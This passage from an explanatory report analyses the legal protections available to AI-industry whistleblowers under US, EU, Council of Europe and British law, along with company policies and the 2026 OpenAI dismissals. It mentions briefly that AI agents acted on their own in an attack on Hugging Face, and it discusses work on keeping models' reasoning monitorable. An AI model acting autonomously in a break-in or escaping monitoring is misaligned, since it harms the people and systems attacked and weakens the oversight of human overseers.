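The rules in California mainly concern retaliation at work. A federal law from 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18, deals with the other threat, which is a lawsuit or prosecution for revealing a trade secret. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, no individual is liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing one if she does so:

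1. in confidence
2. to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney
3. solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She may also put the secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public. If she sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, she can give the secret to her attorney and use it in the case on similar terms.

The immunity covers disclosures to attorneys, so an engineer who can't tell whether a report contains trade secrets, or whether the conduct it describes is illegal, can show it to her own lawyer before deciding whom else to tell. The immunity isn't limited to current employees, because the law protects "an individual".

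The word "solely" may put an employee at risk if she also shows the document to a reporter. The immunity does not cover that second disclosure, and the company can use it to question why she made the first. The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, so an employee covered by SB 53 who reports a danger that breaks no law may be protected from dismissal but have no clear protection from a trade secret suit. Finally, the immunity applies only to trade secret law. By its terms it doesn't protect her from a claim that she broke a confidentiality agreement, although a court might refuse to enforce the agreement on other grounds.

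Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or refer to a policy that explains it, according to GovInfo. A company that doesn't can still sue the employee, but it can't recover attorney's fees or punitive damages. The immunity doesn't cover obtaining the material unlawfully. If an American technician did what Lukasz Krupski did at Tesla, the outcome would probably depend on whether searching an internal website for files outside his job counted as unlawful access.

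### Reports about securities

The SEC's whistleblower programme offers money as well as protection. When a whistleblower's information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the programme pays her between 10% and 30% of what the authorities collect. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each.

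To earn an award, a whistleblower has to provide "original information". SEC rules adopted in 2011 define this as information that comes from her independent knowledge or independent analysis and that the SEC doesn't already have from another source. It can't come exclusively from news reports, allegations made in court or government reports, unless she was their source. Independent knowledge means facts she didn't get from public sources. Independent analysis may use public material if it reveals something that people don't generally know.

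The SEC can give an award to a whistleblower who reveals nothing confidential. An engineer could qualify by comparing her company's statements to investors with its published test results and showing that they can't both be true. An outsider could qualify in the same way. The rules also allow an award to someone who "materially adds" to what the SEC already knows, which could include an insider who confirms a rumour with first-hand evidence. Most of the scholarly definitions of whistleblowing would exclude the outsider, and Jubb's would also exclude the engineer.

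Employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit usually can't claim a whistleblower award based on what they learn in that work, though there are exceptions, such as when 120 days have passed since they told their supervisor. A company might argue that some of its safety staff belong in this group, so a tester who hopes for an award would benefit from keeping a record of when she first raised the problem.

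Because of the Digital Realty ruling, the programme protects an employee from retaliation only if she has reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had told Digital Realty that a supervisor had illegally removed some internal controls, according to Courthouse News. He had not told the SEC when the company dismissed him. SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) records that all nine justices ruled against him. If an employee reports a fraud to her manager on Monday, loses her job on Tuesday and writes to the SEC on Wednesday, the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't protect her from the dismissal, because she hadn't yet reported to the SEC.

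She may still have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older law that also protects internal reports. Somers could not use it because he had not complained to the Secretary of Labor within 180 days, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*. Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities, so it is a safer basis for a claim at Google or Microsoft than at a privately owned developer.

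Both laws cover fraud and securities, not safety. They help an AI researcher who reports a danger only if she can connect it to something the company told investors, as Frances Haugen's lawyers did with Facebook's research on teenagers. If the company has honestly told investors that its models may be dangerous, the laws probably won't help her.

### Talking about working conditions

Federal labour law protects some speech that whistleblower laws don't. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It probably protects two engineers who complain to a reporter about working 90-hour weeks before a launch, but it usually doesn't protect an employee who speaks only for herself.

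The National Labor Relations Act protects criticism of a product much less than complaints about working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that a television station in North Carolina could dismiss technicians for disloyalty. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes and didn't mention the dispute. An engineer who tells the public that her company's model is dangerous is in a similar position. She would have a better case if she and her colleagues complained that the team testing the model was exhausted and had half the people it needed, since that is a working condition as well as a danger to the public.

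### Proposed changes in California and Congress

Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. OpenAI had once opposed the law, but on 21 August 2026 the company asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face in July had not triggered any of the state's disclosure rules.

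As Constantin describes it, the request concerned monitoring and security, not whistleblowers, but it could still help them. If the law required a company to report such a break-in, an employee who revealed that the company had hidden one would be reporting a violation. Under the present text, she would have to argue that the break-in itself was illegal, and it is hard to say whose intent matters when AI agents act on their own. The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time for a bill. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about covered employees' reports, which should help legislators judge whether anybody uses the protection.

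The strongest proposal in Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that would let a foreign country or other thieves steal model weights. Employees could not sign these rights away. Reports to the press or to watchdog groups would remain unprotected and, as Bullock and Arnold acknowledge, so would most warnings about highly speculative future harms. Coxon's prediction about the end of the decade would probably be unprotected for that reason.

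Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the Hugging Face attack to show the difference between current law and Grassley's bill. They think it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body. SB 53 would not have helped unless the employee expected more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 victims. Grassley's bill would have required only that the employee reasonably believe there was a substantial and specific danger.

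In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed amending the annual defence bill to include nearly the same protections, this time covering contractors too. In August, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year. They also wrote that the proposals leave important gaps.

Another federal proposal would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office that says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", along with their whistleblower standards. State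 attorneys general could still enforce them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, called blocking state laws a "generational mistake" because states could no longer respond to new dangers.

A separate Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September, and their talks stalled later that month. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. In December 2025, President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

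The effect on whistleblowers would depend on what replaced SB 53. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment rule that also covers violations of federal law. If Congress copied California's duties into federal law, employees could keep reporting breaches much as before. If Congress removed those duties without a comparable replacement, the same report would again concern a broken promise rather than a violation of law.

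### People who have already left

Most of these laws are written for whistleblowers who have a job to protect. California's section 1102.5 refers throughout to an "employee", which a state notice in CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act* defines as a person "employed by an employer". The section forbids a new employer to punish someone for a report she made in an earlier job, but it is much less clear that it helps someone who makes her first report after resigning.

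The usual remedies for retaliation also do little for a former employee who resigned. Reinstatement would return her to a company she chose to leave, back pay would replace a salary she gave up voluntarily, and an order against dismissal is useless because she has already left. Her former employer is more likely to sue her for breach of contract, start an arbitration, or cancel or freeze her shares. She therefore needs immunity from lawsuits and a rule that stops companies from using her equity against her.

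The trade secret immunity comes closest to the first of these, but it covers only suspected violations reported to confidential recipients. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts may also help. A covered employee who signs an exit agreement on her last day is still an employee, so the developer may not make her promise to withhold a protected report. It is uncertain whether she could rely on the ban months later. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address taking back equity, which OpenAI threatened to do in 2024.

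Grassley's bill would clearly improve protection for former employees, because it covers them and makes contractual waivers of its rights unenforceable. It would not have changed much for Coxon, who did not report a specific danger to an authority. His best protection was that he revealed almost nothing confidential, so Anthropic had little to sue over.

### Three statements and three recipients

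The table assumes an engineer who still works for a large frontier developer in California, is not a supervisor and has signed an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. Her opinion is that the company releases models too soon. For the lawful danger, a test has shown that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the company has so far followed every rule. For the illegal act, the company has hidden a critical safety incident from the state, and she has copied the documents that prove it.

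| What she reports | To her manager | To a regulator | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opinion | Probably none. Labour law may help if she and her colleagues are complaining about their own working conditions. | Probably none, unless she also points to a likely violation. | Almost none. She has broken no confidence, so a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed, but the company can dismiss her. |
| A lawful danger | Good under SB 53 if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic. Otherwise weak. | The same, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority. Trade secret immunity is doubtful, because she suspects no violation. | None under these laws. The company can dismiss her and may sue for breach of confidence. |
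| An illegal act, with documents | Strong against retaliation for the report. The company may still object to how she obtained or copied the documents. | The strongest, with protection from retaliation and immunity under trade secret law. California's trade secret exception is the main weakness. | Little or none, even if the documents prove the violation. She risks both dismissal and a lawsuit. |

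## What European and British law protects

European Union and British whistleblower laws protect some disclosures to the press, unlike most American whistleblower laws. When a disclosure is protected, the law can override an employee's confidentiality agreement.

### The Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for the laws of the 27 member states. An employee who loses her job for whistleblowing sues under the national law that implements the directive. Koivula and Koch note in their guide to the directive for AI insiders that in 2024 the European Commission found faults in several of these national laws, including in their rules on retaliation.

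The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members, unpaid trainees, job applicants and former staff. A breach is conduct that breaks EU law in a field the directive lists, such as product safety or privacy, or that defeats the purpose of such a law. Breaches that are very likely to happen also count.

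The person must have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that her information was true and that the directive covered it. She keeps her protection if she makes an honest mistake, but can face penalties for a deliberate lie. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, motive should be irrelevant, so an engineer who reports a breach to get back at her manager has the same protection as one who acts from conscience.

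She may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within another three months. Article 15 also protects her if she goes public, as long as one of these is true:

- She reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
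- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

An engineer who told only her manager, waited three months and then went to a newspaper would have to rely on the danger to the public or on her doubts about the authority to be protected under Article 15. Human extinction would be irreversible damage, but the article requires the danger to come from a breach. Jacob Coxon's September posts did not identify a breach of any law, so they would not have qualified for protection.

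Article 21 frees a person who meets these conditions from liability for the disclosure if she reasonably believed that she needed to reveal the information to expose the breach. This protection covers claims such as defamation, breach of confidence and disclosure of trade secrets, while the American immunity applies only to trade secret law. Article 24 prevents a company from removing these rights by contract, even through an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute.

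She is also free from liability for how she got the information, unless getting it was itself a crime. Under the recitals, this covers reading a co-worker's emails and opening files she doesn't normally use at work. Lukasz Krupski's searches at Tesla were similar, although he worked in Norway, which is outside the EU. But the immunity doesn't extend to superfluous information, and thousands of his colleagues' Social Security numbers would probably have been superfluous.

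If an employee shows that she made a protected report and was then treated badly, the court must presume retaliation unless the company proves that it had proper grounds for its action. In California she must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's action.

### Repeating what is already public

According to recital 43 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, protection should not apply to people who report unsubstantiated rumours or information "already fully available in the public domain". This excludes an engineer who posts a table comparing her company's published promises with its published record, even if the table proves a breach of EU law. The word "fully" leaves some room for argument, since a fact on page 140 of an obscure report may be public without being easy to find. Recitals also aren't binding in the way articles are, but courts use them to interpret the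 articles.

The exclusion makes sense if the directive is meant to bring authorities information they lack. It is harder to reconcile with recital 36, which justifies protection by the whistleblower's economic dependence on the company, since a company can dismiss an engineer for an embarrassing table as easily as for a leaked memo. She would have to rely on ordinary employment law, which still protects her better than employment at will would, because most EU countries require employers to have a valid reason for dismissal.

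### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive to breaches of the Act (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This extension has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the Commission's position before then was that reports about the AI Act were not automatically protected. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the directive already covered the AI Act because the Act was a product safety law.

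The AI Act imposes duties that most countries do not. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An engineer who reports that their company released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore be reporting a breach in Europe, even if the company had broken no law in California. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that one of the most capable models has inadequate cybersecurity.

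Several kinds of danger remain outside the directive or in doubt:

- **Duties that don't apply yet.** In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until then, failing to meet those rules is not a breach. The postponement did not affect Article 87.
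- **Internal use.** Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a report qualifies if the risk comes only from a company's own use of a model. This could be a large gap, since outsiders know least about such models.
- **Scientific research.** The Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.
- **National security.** The directive leaves this to the member states, along with the protection of classified information.
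- **Other lawful dangers.** A company may meet all its duties and still build something dangerous.

Since November 2025, insiders have been able to report directly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any official EU language from people with a professional connection to a developer. The office can ask questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so the person may go public if the office takes no appropriate action in time.

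People outside the EU can also use the tool. AIWI, which advised on its design, points out that an employee in California would get confidentiality but no protection from retaliation under European law. Critics without a professional connection to a developer can use a separate complaints tool. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes that tool as open to any person or organisation but not anonymous.

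### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including Britain and Norway. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression. Governments must respect this freedom themselves and must sometimes protect it against private employers.

In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the head of the press department at the Moldovan prosecutor general's office had given a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The office dismissed him, and the court found that this violated Article 10. It set out six criteria for cases in which an employee reveals confidential information:

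1. whether she had another effective channel
2. the public interest in the information
3. whether the information was authentic
4. the harm to the employer
5. whether she acted in good faith
6. how severe the punishment was.

The European Court of Human Rights revised how it applies these criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, had given a journalist 14 corporate tax returns and two covering letters. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000. The government argued that Halet's disclosure added little because a colleague had already leaked 45,000 confidential pages, 20,000 of them from tax documents. The court ruled for Halet by twelve votes to five, holding that the public interest outweighed the harm (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection*). An insider can therefore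 add something of value to a debate that others have already begun.

In *Halet* the judges still preferred internal reports but accepted direct external ones in circumstances such as an unreliable internal channel, likely retaliation, or information that concerns "the very essence of the activity" of the employer. The last of these could help an engineer who thinks that her AI company's central project is dangerous, because asking her managers to stop it may be futile.

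The court also ranked information by its public interest. Unlawful conduct carries the most weight, followed by lawful but reprehensible conduct, and then by matters that merely cause public controversy. A hidden safety incident that the company had a duty to report would fall in the first category, and a lawful but reckless cut in testing in the second. The court might protect disclosure of that cut even if it fell outside the directive. However, the court also considers the whistleblower's motive, including any personal grievance or hope of gain, which is irrelevant under the directive.

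The *Guja* criteria concern people who break a duty of confidence. If a case raises no issue of "loyalty, reserve and discretion", the court doesn't ask whether the speaker tried another channel first. It declined to treat a Polish civil servant as a whistleblower, partly because he had no privileged access to the information and did not seem to be bound by secrecy. A former employee who publishes only her opinion would therefore have an ordinary free-expression case, and wouldn't need to prove wrongdoing or show that she had first complained to her manager.

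Current employees have less freedom to criticise their company than former employees, because they owe it some loyalty. In *Herbai v. Hungary* (2019), a bank had dismissed a human-resources expert for his part in a website about personnel management. The European Court of Human Rights considered the nature of what he wrote, his motives, the damage to the bank and the severity of the punishment, and found that the Hungarian courts had failed to protect his freedom of expression. But in *Palomo Sánchez v. Spain* (2011), the court accepted the dismissal of trade unionists whose newsletter had insulted colleagues with a crude cartoon. An engineer who calmly argues that her company releases models too early resembles Herbai much more than the unionists.

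The European Court of Human Rights is a slow remedy because applicants must usually go through their national courts first. Halet won there more than ten years after he gave the journalist the documents.

### Protected disclosures in Britain

Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law. Its own rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998 and later. Section 43B covers disclosures that a worker reasonably believes are in the public interest and tend to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and the deliberate concealment of either. Danger to anyone's health or safety also counts, even if the company has broken no law. Protection for reporting lawful dangers is much wider here than under California's SB 53.

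The conditions depend on the recipient:

- **Her employer or her own lawyer.** Meeting section 43B is generally enough.
- **A regulator on the official list.** She must also reasonably believe that the matter is within that regulator's remit and that what she says is substantially true.
- **The press or the public.** She must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. In most cases she must also have told her employer or a listed regulator already, or reasonably fear retaliation if she does. If there is no listed regulator for the matter, a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy the evidence is enough.

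Section 43H does not require an earlier report or a fear of retaliation if the wrongdoing or danger is "exceptionally serious". The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that a disclosure can also be protected if the worker makes it after leaving the job.

Critics' claims often fail because what they said does not count as "information". In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), the tribunal explained that a hospital worker gives information if she says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks, but makes an allegation if she says only that the hospital is breaking safety rules. Some later tribunals treated information and allegations as mutually exclusive. The Court of Appeal corrected them in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), ruling that an allegation can also be information if it has "sufficient factual content and specificity" to show the wrongdoing. Context can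 supply the facts, for example if the worker points at used needles on the floor while making her allegation. Kilraine still lost, because her complaint of "inappropriate behaviour" was too vague.

"The company is reckless" would fail this test for the same reason, while "managers cut the safety test from six weeks to one" would probably pass. The detail that makes a statement a likely breach of confidence therefore also helps qualify it for protection. An employee who says "testing is rushed" may reveal enough to break her contract but too little to be protected. Coxon's estimate that humanity would "more likely than not" lose control describes a danger to health and safety, but a tribunal would look for the facts behind it.

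British law doesn't require the information to be secret. Under section 43L, telling someone what they already know counts as a disclosure if it brings the information to their attention. The engineer's table of public promises contains specific facts, and if these tend to show a danger or a breach of a legal obligation, she might qualify in Britain, although recital 43 would exclude her in the EU.

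Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. This applies to employment contracts and to settlements signed on leaving. The rest of the agreement stays in force, so a clause against criticism can still cover an opinion that contains no information. Section 43J is narrower than Article 21 of the directive because it cancels contract terms but does not give the worker general immunity from claims such as defamation.

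### One post under four systems

Suppose a former engineer posts: "The company is reckless. Before the last release, managers cut the main safety test from six weeks to one." She signed a non-disclosure agreement but no non-disparagement clause, and she told nobody before she posted. The model is one of the most capable on the European market. Each row of the table assumes she worked in the place it covers, under that place's law.

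| System | "The company is reckless" | "Managers cut the main safety test from six weeks to one" |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Not covered, because it gives no information about a breach. | Protected if she reasonably believed that the cut broke the AI Act and that Article 15 let her go straight to the public. |
| Human rights convention | Ordinary free expression on a matter of public interest, with a strong claim to protection. | The six criteria apply. Even a lawful cut may count as reprehensible, but she must explain why she tried no other channel. |
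| Britain | Too vague to be a protected disclosure. | Probably information about a danger. Protected if the danger was exceptionally serious, or if she feared retaliation, and if going public was reasonable. |
| California | No whistleblower protection, but no breach of contract either. | No protection for telling the public, and she risks a lawsuit. |

She would have a better chance of protection if she had reported her concerns before going public. In Britain, an earlier report to her manager could have made a later disclosure to the press eligible for protection. Under the directive, she would have needed to tell an authority such as the AI Office and give it time to act.

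The result for her opinion would be different if she had signed a non-disparagement clause. Neither the directive nor section 43J would stop the clause from applying when she called the company reckless, because that statement is not a protected disclosure. In Europe and Britain she could still argue that a court would violate her freedom of expression by enforcing the clause, but the company would answer that she had agreed to it. She could then have a stronger legal right to reveal the secret about the test than to call the company reckless.

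## Company rules on sharing information, and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

An AI company can promise its staff more protection than the law requires. In October 2024, a few months after Kelsey Piper's articles about its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish a whistleblowing policy. It published a much longer version in January 2026, and by then Anthropic had released a policy too.

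### What the policies cover

The first *Raising Concerns Policy* from OpenAI (2024) took up three pages, and the revised one from OpenAI (2026) takes up thirteen.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | Breaches of laws or company policies on AI safety | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
| Handling of reports | Investigation of misconduct, with no deadlines | For misconduct, an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days |
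| Outside recipients | Government agencies that enforce laws | The same agencies, Congress, and other public bodies authorised to receive reports |
| Former staff | No mention | Protection where EU law requires it |
| Press and public | No protection for going public | No protection, except in the limited circumstances that EU law allows |

Under the 2024 version, an employee who thought a lawful release was dangerous had to take her complaint to the team responsible for the decision. Now she can take it to OpenAI's compliance team, anonymously if she prefers, and that team may pass it to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The compliance team checks whether "the right decision makers" had enough information when they decided, but it does not formally investigate the concern itself. If OpenAI's leaders knew about the danger and accepted it, she may learn only that the right people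 made the decision.

OpenAI's 2026 policy allows staff to report to an outside authority without telling the company first. This addresses one of the complaints whistleblowers made to the SEC in 2024. The policy also names Congress as a recipient of reports, which California's AI law might not do.

METR and other private evaluators are not on the list of authorities. The policy counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct but doesn't specify who can authorise such disclosure. An employee who works with evaluators would have to find that out from her manager or another document.

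Neither version forbids employees from giving their opinions in public or promises to protect them if they do. The 2026 policy protects "internal discussion, disagreement, and debate". When it announced the revision, OpenAI (2026) said it still distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It said confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

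Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic described wider internal rules in its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, before it had published a policy. It said these rules covered misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, the public or evaluators. OpenAI ticked the other four kinds of concern on the institute's list, but not that one.

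The survey also asked whether companies protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels had failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all claimed full protection. OpenAI added that its policy "specifically protects" disclosures to government agencies, but the policy then in force made no such promise about journalists. xAI claimed only limited protection, for reports to a regulator, so its rule may have been much the same as OpenAI's.

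Other companies have published less. Google has a public code of conduct and says several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba tells staff in its code of ethics to report breaches of laws or company policies to a compliance officer, and promises not to retaliate. Karl Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent AIWI a legal demand to stop campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

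AIWI considers OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI developer. It found that the revision at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations but left several gaps. The policy states no way for employees to appeal and does not establish that they could enforce its promises in court. An employment contract that lets OpenAI dismiss someone at any time may override a promise not to retaliate, except where a statute backs the promise.

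AIWI warns that internal reporting can be dangerous, and cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved internal whistleblowers. That figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting outside the company. If about 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, they would bring about 90% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

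### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had objected internally to a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. She doubted that OpenAI could keep teenagers away from it. OpenAI told her the dismissal was for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said the allegation was false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

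The fact that a dismissal followed an objection is only weak evidence that the objection caused it, because raising objections is part of a policy executive's job. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in a company's safety and policy teams object to something every year, and that the company dismisses five of the 100 for unrelated reasons. On average, four of those five will have objected to something in the previous year, and each of the four can truthfully say that the company dismissed her after she raised a concern.

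OpenAI's personnel files could provide better evidence by showing whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister objected to adult mode, who decided to investigate, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who had not objected to anything. OpenAI holds most of this evidence and has good reasons not to publish a colleague's complaint. Both explanations could be partly true if managers took a real complaint more seriously because they already found her troublesome.

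Even if she proved the motive, she might not win a case under California's general whistleblower law, because objecting to a lawful product is not reporting a violation. She would have a better claim if she had told her managers that the plan would break a law, such as one that protects children.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported the dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov.

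Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for the evaluator METR. Critics complained that METR got too little time and material during its six days of access. METR therefore had reason to want more than Korbak's employer had agreed to give it. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

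In its first statement, OpenAI said an investigation had "confirmed" that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no examples.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They also posted separate accounts on X.

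Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It did not tell him which message was the problem or when he had sent it. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation during the work, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

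Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it for signs of trouble, but this is harder with newer models. Balesni says he discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any.

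Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

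The three also deny being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about a less monitorable design behind GPT-6 Astra. They say they had no reason to leak it, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to reply.

Chan reports that OpenAI answered on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees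 for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### How far the two accounts conflict

The researchers' letter ends by recommending that OpenAI give outside evaluators the access it has promised them, keep its models monitorable, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with all three recommendations. This is some evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but agreeing is easy. Giving METR the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September would be much stronger evidence.

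OpenAI's agreement also raises doubts about the "clear policies" it cited. As part of the third recommendation, the researchers asked it to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, so that nobody has to guess. If OpenAI agrees that staff need this, its rules on such work were probably not very clear in September. It could still have had a clear rule against whatever the three did, such as a ban on sending certain files outside the company.

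The researchers' denials are narrower than they first appear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they did not "believe" their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. That statement is about whether they had permission, and Korbak could hardly have helped METR without sharing non-public information. Balesni's denial concerns only intellectual property, but a confidentiality agreement can cover more than that.

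Balesni also invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". But an employer with a genuine reason for a firing might not write either, because its lawyers may tell it to say as little as possible before a lawsuit, or because it may be unable to describe a secret without revealing it. OpenAI's public silence is therefore weak evidence of a pretext. Its silence towards Korbak is somewhat stronger evidence, if his account is right, because he presumably already knew whatever he allegedly told METR.

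Very little is known about the information. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean many things. OpenAI has not named the recipients. Early reports said all three had allegedly shared information with an outside safety group, but Wang says she shared nothing with anyone outside. OpenAI uses the same phrase, "mishandled sensitive information", for all three, which makes it hard to tell whether it accuses her of the same thing as the others.

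### Employees doing their job, careless handlers or whistleblowers

Each of the three could fit any of these descriptions, depending on facts that OpenAI has not published. The table lists the facts that would support each description.

| | Doing the job | Handling secrets carelessly | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He told METR only what OpenAI had assigned or allowed him to tell it. | He gave METR material outside its inquiry, or used a channel that OpenAI had forbidden. | He showed METR wrongdoing that OpenAI was hiding. |
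| Balesni | Managers with authority to approve his outside contacts knew what he shared and agreed. | He left confidential details in a document, or sent it to someone no manager had approved. | His material showed wrongdoing, and he gave it to people who could act on it. |
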